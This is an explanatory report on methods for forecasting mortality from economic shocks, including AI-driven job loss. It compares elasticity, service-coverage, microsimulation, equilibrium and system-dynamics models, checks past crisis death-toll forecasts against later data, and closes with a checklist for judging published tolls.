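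A country that changes who is entitled to care can still lose the money that pays for it. Taxes supplied 34 percent of the Greek insurer's revenue in 2022, and most of the rest presumably came from contributions linked to work. If AI displaced many contributors, the insurer would have less money to pay for the care of the same number of patients.

Governments can protect particular health budgets while they cut other spending. Ireland and Portugal both had deep recessions after 2008. Ireland made large cuts to public health services and its tuberculosis detection rate fell, while Portugal initially protected those services and its rate did not fall. A comparison of two countries is weak evidence, but Reeves and colleagues found that across all 21 countries, detection fell more where spending on public health services fell more, even after they accounted for the size of the recession.

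Higher spending also seems to have helped in Brazil. Hone and colleagues divided municipalities into thirds by how much they spent per poor person on Bolsa Família, a cash-transfer program. Each percentage-point rise in unemployment was associated with 0.78 more deaths per 100,000 people per quarter in the lowest third and 0.61 more in the middle third, with no significant increase in the highest. When they grouped municipalities by health spending instead, deaths rose significantly with unemployment only in the lowest third. Spending may not explain these differences, because places that spend more may also be richer or have lost fewer jobs. Hone and colleagues could not check whether those places lost fewer jobs because they had unemployment figures only for whole states.

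*Child morbidity and mortality associated with alternative policy responses to the economic crisis in Brazil* used a simulation to estimate that if Brazil kept its coverage of cash transfers and primary care instead of cutting it, under-5 mortality would be 8.6 percent lower in 2030, and almost 20,000 fewer children would die between 2017 and 2030. The size of that benefit depends on how deep the cuts would otherwise have been, which the researchers had to assume.

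The evidence on removing fees is less encouraging, at least when governments do little else. In 2015, Greece abolished the 5-euro fee for outpatient visits and the 25-euro fee for hospital admissions at public facilities, and a year later it opened those facilities to uninsured people. Yet catastrophic spending affected 32 percent of the poorest fifth of households in 2023, up from 23 percent in 2008. Patients still had to pay part of the cost of many medicines, with no overall limit, and public facilities had long waits and too few staff. Chletsos and Economou recommend capping each household's payments according to its income. A cap would help a displaced worker who needs medicine every month, as long as the medicine is in stock.

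## Choosing a forecasting model

Forecasters have to combine several models because no single one covers every step from AI adoption to deaths. Each kind needs different data and fails in different circumstances.

### Elasticity models

An elasticity model needs only the number of deaths expected on the baseline, the percentage change in income, and the elasticity that links them:

extra deaths = baseline deaths × elasticity × percentage change in income / 100

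Suppose a low-income country expects 25,000 infant deaths a year and its income falls by 4 percent. With an elasticity of −0.56, the model gives 560 extra deaths.

The same arithmetic works for adults in a rich country, with the number of displaced workers in place of national income. If 100,000 displaced men would otherwise have a 3 in 1,000 risk of dying each year, and job loss raises that risk by 17 percent, 51 more of them die each year.

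A forecaster has to measure the shock in the same way as the study that produced the elasticity. Headey and Ruel measured departures from a country's usual growth, so a country that normally grows by 6 percent and slows to 1 percent has a shock of −5 percentage points, even though its economy is still growing. To project child wasting in 2021, they subtracted each country's average growth in 2010–2019 from its growth in 2020. India's shock was −14.9 percent, which raised its projected wasting rate from 20.8 to 26.3 percent.

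Headey and Ruel projected 9.4 million additional children with wasting across 104 countries. India accounted for 6.5 million of them, so an error in its figures could have substantially changed the total. Headey and Ruel call the total a likely upper bound because governments introduced unusual support for households in 2020.

Elasticity models fail when a shock is much larger than those in the original data or hits different people. In Peru, a forecast based on the usual relationship would have missed most of the extra infant deaths. Elasticities can also go out of date. Using the older estimate of how income affects infant deaths instead of the newer one by Shapira and colleagues would raise predicted deaths by about 70 percent, although the two studies covered different countries.

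### Service-coverage models

The Lives Saved Tool is free software that estimates how deaths among mothers and young children change when more or fewer people receive care. According to *Overview of the Lives Saved Tool (LiST)* (Walker, Tam and Friberg, 2013), the user enters the number of deaths from each cause and the share of people who receive each of about 70 interventions (its coverage). The software also needs each intervention's effectiveness, which is the share of deaths from a given cause that it prevents among those who receive it.

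In their example, a country has 10,000 child deaths from diarrhea. A new vaccine reaches half of all children and prevents half of the deaths among those who receive it, so deaths fall to 7,500. A second intervention with the same coverage and effectiveness brings them down to 5,625. It prevents 1,875 deaths rather than another 2,500 because it can only save children whom the vaccine has not already saved.

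To forecast the effects of job losses, a forecaster runs the calculation in reverse. If E is the effectiveness of a treatment and its coverage falls from C₀ to C₁, then

deaths after = deaths before × (1 − E × C₁) / (1 − E × C₀).

Suppose the country with 7,500 deaths cuts its budget and vaccine coverage falls from 50 to 30 percent. Deaths rise to 7,500 × 0.85 / 0.75, or 8,500.

The forecaster has to work out separately how far coverage will fall. Roberton, Carter and colleagues (2020), in *Early estimates of the indirect effects of the COVID-19 pandemic*, used this formula for 118 countries:

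coverage reduction = 1 − (1 − staff cut) × (1 − supply cut) × (1 − fall in demand) × (1 − fall in access)

Four cuts of 5 percent together reduce coverage by 18.5 percent. In the earlier health budget example, clinics could buy 23 percent less imported medicine. If 5 percent of patients also stopped coming because they had lost income, coverage of treatments that need those medicines would fall by 27 percent. The formula assumes the causes are unrelated. If patients stay away because the clinic has run out of medicine, the reduction will be closer to 23 percent.

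The tool does not model income or food markets, so Roberton and colleagues assumed that wasting would rise by 10, 20 or 50 percent. Wasting caused about a fifth of the additional child deaths in their scenarios. A forecaster can replace the assumed rise in wasting with an estimate from an elasticity model.

Researchers have tested the tool against measured deaths. Walker and colleagues report close agreement in three comparisons, covering newborn care in South Asia, mosquito nets in sub-Saharan Africa and a child-health project in Mozambique. *Comparing estimates of child mortality reduction modelled in LiST* calls the tool "reasonably accurate" in Mozambique, though several of the researchers had links to the project or its funder. Larsen, Friberg and Eisele (2011), in *Comparison of Lives Saved Tool model child mortality estimates against measured data*, compared the tool's estimates with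 data from four studies of mosquito control in Africa. Friberg also co-wrote the overview of the tool.

All of these programs expanded care, so the comparisons provide little evidence of the tool's accuracy when clinics lose staff and medicines. The tool also keeps the causes of death at their starting proportions unless coverage or a risk factor such as wasting changes. It would miss an increase in injuries among the children of men who lose their jobs, and it leaves out most adults. The same inputs always give the same answer, so the forecaster has to vary them to get a range.

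### Household microsimulation

Household microsimulation can estimate which families can no longer buy enough food, which a fall in average income doesn't show. It starts with a survey of the size, jobs and income of thousands of households. The forecaster decides who loses work, for example by picking clerks at random until 3 percent of jobs are gone. The model then subtracts their wages, adds any benefits, adjusts for prices and counts the people who are now below a food or poverty line.

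In this invented example, the poverty line is 100 per person per month. Two clerks each lose a wage of 400, and the other two households lose a tenth of their income because the clerks spend less.

| Household | People | Income before | Income after | Per person before | Per person after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk who supports her parents and siblings | 6 | 900 | 500 | 150 | 83 |
| Clerk with a working husband and one child | 3 | 900 | 500 | 300 | 167 |
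| Street seller | 4 | 440 | 396 | 110 | 99 |
| Laundry worker | 5 | 350 | 315 | 70 | 63 |

Ten people fall below the poverty line, including four in the street seller's household, where nobody lost a job. The laundry worker's family was already below it, so the number of poor people doesn't reflect that family's loss, even though its children are probably in the most danger. A forecaster should therefore also report how far below the line people fall.

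The results depend on the rule for choosing who loses work. A basic model also leaves out how people respond to job loss. For example, a clerk who loses her job might start selling snacks, and her brother might leave school to earn money.

A forecaster needs another equation to convert projected poverty into projected deaths. *The combined effect of social pensions and cash transfers on child mortality* describes a microsimulation of Brazil that uses municipalities instead of households. The researchers first projected poverty and benefit coverage in each municipality to 2030, under economic crises of three lengths and three policy responses. They then projected the under-5 mortality rate by putting those results into equations fitted to data from 2004–2019.

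*Evaluation and Forecasting Analysis of the Association of Conditional Cash Transfer* compares similar policies across Latin America. In a crisis of medium length, the most generous policy would prevent about 114,500 deaths of children under 5 between 2020 and 2030, compared with the baseline policy. This estimate depends on the past association between cash transfers and lower mortality. If part of that association exists because richer or better-run places had lower mortality anyway, the forecast will be too optimistic, however detailed the simulation is.

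### Economy-wide equilibrium models

Job losses can also change wages and prices for people who keep their jobs. Economists estimate these changes with computable general equilibrium models. The inputs are a table of what each industry, household and government buys and sells in one year, and estimates of how each responds to prices. The model then calculates the prices and wages at which supply equals demand in every market. The results can include food prices, tax revenue and wages for each type of worker.

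A single labor market shows how much the treatment of wages matters. Suppose AI reduces the number of workers that employers want at current wages by 5 percent. For each 1 percent fall in wages, employers want 1 percent more workers and 0.25 percent of workers withdraw. If wages fall by w percent, supply equals demand when

−5 + w = −0.25w.

Wages fall by 4 percent and employment by 1 percent, but if wages can't fall, employment drops by the full 5 percent. Standard versions of these models let wages adjust until everyone who wants a job at the new wage has one. A forecaster who took the number of displaced workers from such a model would probably predict too few deaths.

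Many of these models also compare the economy before and after it has adjusted, which leaves out the years people spend waiting for work. Economists usually set a model's parameters to reproduce the starting year exactly, so a good fit to that year doesn't test the model's predictions.

Headey and Ruel note that an earlier projection used income losses from an equilibrium model, MIRAGRODEP, and estimated 9.3 million additional wasted children. This is very close to the 9.4 million they projected using growth estimates from the International Monetary Fund. But both projections took the link between income and wasting from Headey and Ruel's research, so the agreement does not confirm that link.

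### System dynamics

A system dynamics model can show how job losses lead to more job losses. The modeler divides the economy into stocks, such as the number of people in work, and flows, such as layoffs and hires. Each flow has an equation, and the computer uses these equations to update the stocks one period at a time, tracing how they change over months or years.

The simplest such loop needs only one number. Suppose AI displaces 100 workers, and every lost job reduces spending enough to destroy another f jobs. If f is less than 1, the total loss is

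100 × (1 + f + f² + …) = 100 / (1 − f).

The total is 143 jobs if f is 0.3, 250 if it is 0.6 and 1,000 if it is 0.9. If f is 1 or more, losses keep growing until something outside the loop, such as government spending, stops them. Small errors in f change the total much more when f is high. Raising f from 0.3 to 0.4 adds 24 jobs to the total, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 500.

Occhipinti and colleagues proposed a loop of this kind for AI, and *Generative AI may create a socioeconomic tipping point through labour displacement* simulates it using Australian data. As firms use more AI relative to labor, job losses weaken demand, while new kinds of work offset some of the losses.

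In the simulation, even a moderate increase in AI relative to labor could double labor underutilization by mid-2050. Underutilization covers unemployed people and workers who want more hours. Disposable income per person would be 26 percent lower (95 percent interval 21 to 32 percent) and consumption 21 percent lower (14 to 28 percent).

These results depend on how many workers AI replaces, how quickly new jobs appear, how much households cut their spending and what the government does. Job creation seems especially important, because new jobs would have to appear at least 10.8 times as fast to prevent the fall in income.

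The simulation also has a threshold beyond which consumption falls despite rapid job creation. Such a threshold could arise if AI also does much of the new work. To employ 100 people, an economy has to create 200 jobs if AI fills half of them, and 1,000 if it fills 90 percent.

The fall in income seems too large to come from lost hours alone. If a tenth of the labor force is underutilized now, doubling that share affects another tenth, and some of those people would still work part-time. Most of the 26 percent fall would then have to come from lower pay or other effects in the model. A forecaster should check the assumptions behind those effects before using the figure. The 95 percent interval can't account for the possibility that the loop is wrong, for example because the owners of AI companies spend their profits in ways that create jobs.

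A three-year forecast shouldn't use the 2050 result either. Spread evenly over 25 years, a 26 percent loss is about 1.2 percent a year, or 3.5 percent after three years. Other system dynamics models can give much milder results. Moosavihaghighi's *System Dynamics Analysis of AI's Socioeconomic Impact* finds that competition from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek could raise US unemployment to 6.5 percent. Forecasters can use system dynamics to explore how a job shock might grow, but they need other evidence to judge how likely that growth is.

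### Early-warning models of food crises

Humanitarian agencies grade food insecurity on a five-phase scale, in which phase 3 is a crisis, phase 4 an emergency and phase 5 a famine. *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning* (Machefer, Ronco and colleagues, 2026) used records from 80 countries to predict which areas would be in phase 3 or worse three, six or nine months later. The inputs include rainfall, vegetation, conflict, food prices, economic growth and, where available, the previous assessment.

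The researchers trained their models on past months, tested them on the next four, then moved forward in time and repeated the process. Their best models beat a rule that repeated the latest assessment. These models could not reliably predict emergencies because emergencies were too rare in the data.

The main accuracy score should be compared with the score for random guessing, which equals the share of cases that are crises. A perfect model scores 1. For Afghanistan, the score was 0.963 under one classification system, but 90.7 percent of cases were crises, so guessing would have scored 0.907. Under another system, the score was only 0.404, but guessing would have scored 0.293. The model with the lower score therefore beat guessing by a wider margin, 0.111 compared with 0.056.

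News reports may help these models respond faster. Balashankar, Subramanian and Fraiberger (2023) found in *Predicting food crises using news streams* that information from 11.2 million articles improved predictions up to 12 months ahead in 21 countries. News of call-center closures could appear well before official income data.

But a model that predicts crises well may not be able to predict the effects of AI job losses. Machefer and colleagues did not include employment as an input, and they used GDP growth figures from two years earlier. A fall in GDP in 2027 would therefore not affect the predictions until 2029, although a rise in food prices would affect them sooner.

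A variable can also predict crises well without causing them. The level of food prices was the strongest predictor of a crisis, but Machefer and colleagues found no detectable effect of that level on crisis risk three months later. Sudden price spikes raised the risk by 1.0 percentage point. Conflict events were weak predictors but raised it by 1.7 to 4.9 points, depending on the data source. Entering a hypothetical price rise into the prediction model would therefore not measure the harm from that rise. The causal estimates are more suitable for that purpose, though unmeasured factors could explain some of them.

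### Structured expert forecasts

Experts can estimate quantities for which there is little data, such as how many jobs AI will displace by 2030. Each expert gives probabilities for a precisely defined outcome, and the forecaster combines them. Suppose one expert is confident that AI will displace 0 to 2 percent of jobs and another that it will displace 8 to 12 percent. The average of their best guesses is 5.5 percent, which both consider very unlikely. Averaging their probability distributions with equal weight keeps both ranges in the forecast, which matters if large shocks do disproportionate harm. Karger and colleagues pooled economists' distributions in a similar way.

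The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), founded by the US Agency for International Development in 1985, provides an unusually long record of expert forecasts. Its analysts combine data on weather, prices and livelihoods with assumptions about what will happen next. *An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network* (2024) compared their short-term projections with later assessments in 24 African countries and Yemen. The analysts predicted the correct food insecurity phase 78 percent of the time. Assuming no change would have been right 76 percent of the time, so the analysts made only about one-twelfth fewer errors.

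Accuracy was about 92 percent in Uganda and Cameroon, where conditions were fairly stable, but 57 percent in Somalia and 60 percent in South Sudan. HeiGIT, a geoinformation institute in Heidelberg, found similar accuracy in Somalia for 2017–2025, at 61.8 percent for FEWS NET and 64.5 percent for another classification system. *Five levels of famine prevention* cites an evaluation in which only 29 percent of famine forecasts were correct, though some of the incorrect forecasts may have brought in aid that prevented a famine.

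Experts seem to have the most trouble forecasting sudden changes, such as rapid AI displacement. They can also be wrong about health effects. Half of the experts surveyed about the Great Recession thought it had raised US mortality, which it probably lowered. Forecasters should use expert judgment mainly to estimate the size of the job shock and rely on studies for its effect on health.

### How errors multiply along a chain

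Chaining models means using the output of one as the input to the next. In this invented example, a country that exports office services loses some of its foreign clients. Each error factor describes an 80 percent range, so a factor of 2 means the true value is probably between half and twice the central estimate.

| Link | Central estimate | Error factor |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of foreign orders | 10 percent | 3 |
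| Fall in household income for each 10 percent of orders lost | 1 percent | 1.5 |
| Rise in infant deaths for each 1 percent of income lost | 0.4 percent | 2 |
| Infant deaths on the baseline | 40,000 | 1.1 |

The central estimate is a 0.4 percent increase in infant deaths, or 160 deaths. If the errors are independent, the error factor for the whole chain is

exp(√((ln 3)² + (ln 1.5)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 1.1)²)) = 3.9.

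The 80 percent range is therefore about 40 to 630 deaths. If every estimate were wrong by its full factor in the same direction, the combined error would be a factor of 3 × 1.5 × 2 × 1.1, or 9.9, and the toll could be as low as 16 or as high as 1,600. Errors are often correlated. For example, a foreign recession that cuts orders more than expected may also reduce aid to clinics, which would make each lost dollar more harmful.

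The link with the largest error accounts for most of the error in the total. Narrowing the error factor for lost orders from 3 to 2 reduces the whole chain's factor from 3.9 to 2.9, while perfect data on baseline deaths would leave the chain's factor at 3.9. A forecaster with limited time should therefore work on the link with the largest error, even if another link has better data.

The average toll is also higher than 160, because an overestimate can add far more deaths than an underestimate can remove. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average is about 280. If the chain contains a threshold or a loop, the formula for the error factor no longer works, and the forecaster has to draw a random value for every link, run the whole chain and repeat this thousands of times.

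Linking models can also introduce errors. An equilibrium model might produce a fall in GDP when the next equation takes household income as its input. Adding all the deaths estimated by the Lives Saved Tool to an estimate based on GDP would count some deaths twice. A one-way chain of models also leaves out feedback, such as sick workers earning less.

### Models for three kinds of country

The best combination depends on how job losses reach people and which data the country has.

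| Country | Size of the shock | Effect on households | Effect on health | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich country | Expert forecasts of jobs lost | Microsimulation based on a labor-force survey | Death rates from mass-layoff studies | Deaths among people who keep their jobs |
| Service exporter | Scenarios for foreign orders | Equilibrium model, then microsimulation | Child-mortality elasticity for household income | Loss of foreign orders |
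| Low-income food importer | Scenarios for aid, remittances and the exchange rate | Simple estimates of lost income and food prices | Elasticities for child deaths and wasting; Lives Saved Tool for large service cuts | Losing income and health care together |

In a rich country, few children die, so the Lives Saved Tool would add little. A microsimulation can model men and women separately and identify workers who would lose their health insurance. For people who keep their jobs, a forecaster can use the formula that Finkelstein and colleagues derived from the Great Recession. In a limited test, it predicted the direction of the change in mortality for three other kinds of job loss. None of these involved office automation, so the forecaster should still show results with and without the formula.

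An equilibrium model is most useful for the service exporter, because losing foreign clients could affect the exchange rate, tax revenue and wages at the same time. If nobody has a suitable model, a forecaster can calculate each effect separately and use a wide range. Building a new model would do little to reduce uncertainty about foreign orders.

A low-income country that imports food may have an old household survey and incomplete death records, so a simple model with clearly stated assumptions is probably better than a detailed one. If donors cut aid, the forecaster also needs models for particular diseases. *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions* cites an estimate that US aid could prevent 3.3 million deaths a year, including 1.6 million from HIV/AIDS. The Lives Saved Tool takes HIV deaths from a linked program, the AIDS Impact Module, so a forecaster who ran the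 tool without updating that program could miss much of the toll. Early-warning models can help agencies decide where to send food over the next few months, but they should not be used to estimate deaths caused by AI.

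## How earlier forecasts of crisis deaths turned out

Researchers have used elasticities, service-coverage models and similar methods to forecast deaths from the financial crisis of 2008–2009, the COVID-19 recession of 2020 and the cuts in foreign aid that began in 2025. These forecasts are hard to check because many of the predicted deaths were in countries that record deaths poorly. But one of the forecasts for 2020 contains a clear mistake, and later data suggest that others were too high.

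### Infant deaths in Africa in 2009

In early 2009, newspapers and blogs were publishing high estimates of how many African infants would die because of the financial crisis. In *How Many More Infants Are Likely to Die in Africa*, World Bank economists Friedman and Schady (2009) estimated 30,000 to 50,000 such deaths in sub-Saharan Africa that year, which they described as much lower than many of the figures in circulation.

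They used the birth histories of 639,000 children in 30 countries. A 1 percent fall in GDP per person was associated with 0.34 to 0.62 more infant deaths per 1,000 births, depending on how they removed long-term trends. They multiplied this estimate by each country's "growth shortfall", the difference between its growth in 2008 and the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) projection for 2009. If growth slowed from 5 percent to 2 percent, for example, the shortfall would be 3 percentage points and infant mortality would rise by 1.0 to 1.9 per 1,000 births.

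Their later paper, *How many infants likely died in Africa* (2012), estimated 28,000 to 50,000 infant deaths. The estimate combines growth shortfalls with the same birth histories used in the first one, rather than counting deaths, so the agreement between the two does not confirm the forecast.

Counting the deaths might not have settled the matter either. Sub-Saharan Africa had roughly 30 million births a year, so the forecast amounts to 1.0 to 1.7 extra deaths per 1,000 births. Infant mortality in the study's data normally fell by about 2.6 per 1,000 each year. Even if the forecast was right, mortality would therefore have kept falling in 2009, only more slowly, and the difference would have been hard to detect in surveys.

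Friedman and Schady expected virtually all the extra deaths to be among girls, which makes their forecast easier to test than one that gives only a total. If 40,000 more girls died, girls' mortality would rise by about 2.7 per 1,000, enough to cancel a normal year's decline, while boys' mortality would continue to fall. Later birth histories could reveal such a gap.

### The forecasts for 2020

The COVID-19 pandemic killed few children directly, but researchers expected many to die because of lost income and disrupted health care.

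| Forecast | Additional deaths | Increase | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roberton and colleagues, mildest scenario | 253,500 children under 5 in six months | 9.8 percent | Coverage of care falls by 10 to 19 percent, wasting rises by 10 percent |
| Roberton and colleagues, most severe scenario | 1,157,000 children under 5 in six months | 44.7 percent | Coverage of care falls by 39 to 52 percent, wasting rises by 50 percent |
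| Shapira and colleagues | 267,208 infants in a year | 6.8 percent | Growth is 9.3 points lower than expected, on average |
| Cardona and colleagues | 282,996 children under 5 in a year | 1.5 percent | GDP per person falls by 5 percent in every country |

The forecasts differ in the percentage increases they predict, although three of these totals are similar, at roughly 250,000 to 280,000 deaths. Cardona and colleagues wrote that their estimates matched the lower range of earlier ones. Yet the percentage increase in monthly child deaths in Roberton and colleagues' mildest scenario is more than six times the increase from a 5 percent recession in the Cardona study.

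Roberton and colleagues described their scenarios as hypothetical, not as predictions. Shapira and colleagues came closer to a forecast. They measured the shock as the difference between the IMF's 2020 growth projections from October 2019 and those from a year later, which is a better baseline than the previous year's growth. India had a shortfall of 17.3 percentage points and accounted for 99,642 of the estimated deaths, or 37 percent. In the published paper, the 95 percent interval for the total is about 112,000 to 422,000.

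Some readers would have mistaken this projection for a count. Healio's headline, *267K more babies died than expected in 2020, worldwide study shows* (2021), presents the deaths as if someone had observed them.

Researchers also projected a rise in malnutrition. *Health and nutritional status of children hospitalized during the COVID-19 pandemic, Bangladesh* cites an estimate that 6.7 million more children would suffer from wasting in the pandemic's first year, on top of 47 million before it. UNICEF's figure for 2024 was 42.8 million, so there was no lasting rise, though surveys could have missed a temporary one.

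### What happened to child deaths

Acosta, Hug and colleagues (2024) provide the broadest check on these forecasts in *Changes in stillbirths and child and youth mortality in 2020 and 2021*. They used data from 2015–2019 to estimate expected deaths among people under 25, then compared the estimates with actual deaths in 112 countries and territories in 2020 and 104 in 2021. In each age group, 70 to 89 percent of places with death registers had the expected mortality. In 2020, more countries had unusually low infant and child mortality than unusually high.

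"Expected" here means within a 95 percent prediction interval, so a modest rise in one country could go unnoticed, but a rise in many countries should still show up. If infant deaths were 6.8 percent above normal everywhere, and each country's interval extended 10 percent either side of the predicted number, about a quarter of countries would show significantly more deaths than expected and almost none would show significantly fewer. Acosta and colleagues found that countries with significantly fewer infant deaths than expected outnumbered those with significantly more, and the pattern was similar in middle-income and rich countries. This is fairly strong evidence against a widespread rise of 6.8 percent in the countries they covered, and a rise of 44.7 percent would have been obvious.

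The evidence is much weaker for the poorest countries. Only 10 of the 112 countries were low-income, and 48 were high-income. For 15 low- and lower-middle-income countries, Acosta and colleagues relied on public hospital records, most of which began in 2018. These records miss children who die at home. If frightened or poor families stayed away from hospitals in 2020, recorded deaths could have fallen while total deaths rose. Shapira and colleagues' projection of 82,239 infant deaths in Africa therefore remains largely untested.

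Deaths did rise in two groups that the forecasts in the table left out. Stillbirths were higher than expected in 11 percent of countries in 2020 and 18 percent in 2021, and mortality at ages 20 to 24 was higher than expected in 27 percent in 2021. AI seems to be hurting the job prospects of people around that age, but the increase in their mortality is weak evidence about the effects of unemployment, because new variants of the virus and drug overdoses could also explain it.

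These results are a reason to extend the range of an AI forecast for middle-income countries down to zero additional infant deaths. The average growth shortfall in upper-middle-income countries in 2020 was 12.5 points, larger than most of the AI shocks considered so far. But 2020 was an unusual recession, so it would be a mistake to discard the earlier evidence that lost income kills infants.

### How one forecast went wrong

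The forecast by Cardona and colleagues is worth examining closely because a reader could have found its problems without any special data.

The most obvious problem is that the Cardona baseline of 19.2 million under-5 deaths a year is almost four times too high. Roberton and colleagues used 431,690 a month, or 5.2 million a year, for countries with almost 98 percent of the world's under-5 deaths. The United Nations estimate for the whole world in 2024 was 4.9 million, according to UNICEF's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026).

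The apparent mistake can inflate a death count about fivefold. In a country with a million births a year and an under-5 mortality rate of 40 per 1,000, about 40,000 young children die each year, but multiplying the rate by all 5 million children under 5 gives 200,000. Cardona and colleagues also wrote that Burundi would lose 9.7 percent of its under-5 population in a 5 percent recession. If that happened every year, 40 percent of children would die before their fifth birthday.

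Applying the study's 1.47 percent increase to 5.2 million deaths gives about 76,000 additional deaths instead of 282,996, so the study's result no longer appears to agree with that of Roberton and colleagues.

Cardona and colleagues set out to estimate a separate relationship between income and child deaths for each country. But their table of the ten countries with the most additional deaths shows the same 1.47 percent increase for each, from China to Niger. They seem to have applied one average relationship everywhere. The ranking therefore reflects only each country's baseline number of deaths and can't help a donor decide which countries are most vulnerable to a recession.

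The interval around the total is also far too narrow. Cardona and colleagues ran 500 simulations and reported a 95 percent interval of 279,779 to 286,400, or about 1 percent either side. It appears to measure how precisely those runs estimate the model's average result. Running 50,000 simulations would make such an interval a tenth as wide without adding any information about child deaths.

If that reading is right, individual simulations varied about 22 times (√500) as much as their average did, and the interval would be roughly 209,000 to 357,000 before correcting the baseline. That interval would still leave out uncertainty about the choice of model. When Cardona and colleagues removed their control variables, the total rose to 402,847.

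### Deaths from the 2025 aid cuts

AI job losses in rich countries could harm poorer ones by leading to aid cuts, so forecasts of deaths from the recent cuts are a useful precedent. In March 2025, the US government announced that it would cancel 83 percent of the programs run by its aid agency, USAID. Several other donors reduced their aid budgets too.

*Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions* gives the best-known forecast, 14.1 million additional deaths by 2030 (range 8.5 to 19.7 million), including 4.5 million among children under 5. The researchers compared funding at its 2023 level with an 83 percent cut in 2025, followed by the possible end of all USAID funding.

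A later study that also covered cuts by other donors forecast 9.4 to 22.6 million deaths by 2030 (Miolene 2026, *Aid cuts could lead to millions of deaths by decade's end*). The lower figure is below the USAID forecast, even though it covers more donors, because it assumes that aid falls by only 11 percent a year, according to *Wealth redistribution policies to mitigate the impact of development assistance defunding*. The uncertainty range for that figure is 6.2 to 12.6 million. The headline of CIDRAP's *Global aid cuts could lead to 23 million deaths by 2030* gives only the severe scenario's result.

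Both forecasts depend on estimates of how many lives aid saved in the past. The USAID study linked high funding to a 32 percent reduction in under-5 mortality, after adjusting for income, health spending and other differences between countries. If donors tended to support governments that were already improving health care, some of that reduction would have happened without the aid.

Disease models avoid this problem by calculating what happens when patients lose treatment. *Effects of reductions in US foreign assistance* used six HIV models and projected 4.1 million additional AIDS deaths in 55 countries from 2025 to 2030, with a range of 1.6 to 6.6 million. The projection assumes the United States stops all its funding and nobody replaces it.

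The Center for Global Development (2025), a research institute, used a simpler method, dividing the funding cuts by the estimated cost of saving a life, which was $3,457 for health aid and $17,837 for humanitarian aid. The result depends heavily on the comparison year. US spending in 2025 was $5.4 billion below its 2023 level, which implies about 510,000 deaths, and $5.1 billion below its 2024 level, which implies about 1 million. The smaller cut implies more deaths because more of it came from health programs, where each dollar saves more lives.

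Even the size of the cut to health aid is uncertain. According to *Financing the transition*, US funding for health aid fell by 67 percent in 2025, and health aid from all donors fell by about 21 percent. The Center for Global Development found that new US commitments to global health were 33 percent below their 2024 level. The two US figures measure different things, but a forecaster who used one instead of the other would double or halve the assumed cut.

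Other governments have also replaced some of the money. Nigeria added $200 million to its health budget, while US health aid to the country may have fallen by about $500 million. Cummins (*Aid cut, lives lost*, 2026) assumed that nobody would replace the lost aid and projected a 45 percent increase in maternal deaths among people in humanitarian need in six African countries, including Nigeria. The increase in Nigeria may be smaller if the new money reaches the same people.

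### What the 2026 data show

Malaria cases in Botswana rose from 290 in 2024 to 2,451 in 2025, and deaths rose from 2 to 16, according to allAfrica's *Botswana Records Sharp Rise in Malaria Cases* (2026). In Burkina Faso, malaria deaths fell from around 3,500 to just under 2,000 over the same period, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026). That report, by a charity that works on malaria there, describes a drop in under-5 deaths from over 2,200 to around 1,300 as "almost 60 percent", but those figures give a drop of about 41 percent.

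Malawi recorded 1.8 million malaria cases in the first half of 2026, down from 2.4 million a year earlier. *Malawi Records Sharp Drop in Malaria Cases* (allAfrica, 2026) reported that the country's malaria program gave much of the credit to mosquito nets distributed in 2024 and 2025. Rainfall also affects malaria, and recorded cases can fall because clinics run out of tests. The figures from these three countries therefore show little about the total effect of the cuts, except that malaria did not get worse everywhere.

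There is better evidence that the USAID cuts caused some deaths. *Trump's team says 'no children' died from USAID cuts* (Daniel, Augustine and colleagues, 2026) describes three children whose parents say that lost medical services played a role in their deaths. The Associated Press has linked deaths in Nepal, Myanmar, Nigeria and Somalia to the cuts, according to ABC News' *What to know about USAID* (2026). US officials have denied that the cuts caused any deaths. Individual cases can refute that claim, but they can't show whether the total is closer to 50,000 or a million.

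The cuts also eliminated the jobs of many people who collected mortality data. The Center for Global Development called all estimates of the toll "guesswork" without better data from the ground, though it said there was little doubt many people had died. An AI shock that reduced health budgets could disrupt the collection of mortality data in the same way.

UN estimates could eventually test the USAID forecast, which implies an average of about 750,000 additional under-5 deaths a year, equal to 15 percent of the 4.9 million in 2024. A rise that large should be visible, although the UN relies on infrequent surveys in many of the affected countries. A small rise would be harder to interpret because progress had apparently stalled before the cuts. Arab News' *Around 4.9 million children under five died in 2024, says UN* (2026) gives totals of 4.9 million for 2022 and 4.8 million for 2023.

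### Whether the warnings prevented deaths

A forecast can turn out wrong because it persuaded governments to act. That may have happened in 2020, but people could use the same argument to excuse any forecast that was too high. Researchers can test the argument by checking each of the forecast's assumptions separately.

Evaluating the scenarios by Roberton and colleagues starts with checking how far health care coverage fell. If governments kept clinics open and coverage barely changed, the scenarios did not occur, so the lack of extra deaths is not evidence against the model. If coverage fell by 20 percent for six months and child deaths did not rise, the model exaggerated the harm.

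The growth assumption used by Shapira and colleagues was largely correct because it came from late 2020, when most of the lost income was already known. If their forecast was too high, it was probably because lost income did less harm than in earlier recessions. Governments gave households unusual support in 2020, and restrictions on movement may have protected children from other infections and accidents. Both could have saved lives even if officials had not read any forecasts.

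It is plausible but unproven that these forecasts prevented the harm they predicted. Researchers would need evidence that a forecast changed a decision to show that it saved lives. Nigeria's lawmakers were responding to the suspension of aid, which they would have noticed without a projected death toll.

Forecasters can avoid much of this ambiguity by publishing estimates of the toll both with and without government support. If the government then provides support, researchers can compare the first estimate with the actual toll. This would be especially useful for AI, because job losses would not come with lockdowns that reduce infections, and governments might not repeat the support they gave in 2020.

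### A checklist for published death tolls

1. Is the number a count, a forecast or a scenario? The paper may have "could" where the headline has "will".
2. Does the baseline match official figures? For children under 5 worldwide, it should be about 5 million deaths a year.
3. How large is the toll as a percentage of normal deaths? Two million additional child deaths over four years would be a 10 percent increase. With an elasticity of −0.4, average incomes would have to be about 25 percent below normal for all four years.
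4. What year or trend did the researchers use to measure the shock? If another reasonable choice doubles the toll, the published range should include both results.
5. Did the assumed shock happen, and was it as large as the researchers assumed?
6. Does the toll allow for governments, donors or families replacing some of the lost money?
7. What uncertainty does the range cover? It is too narrow if more simulations would shrink it or if the researchers' own alternative model falls outside it.
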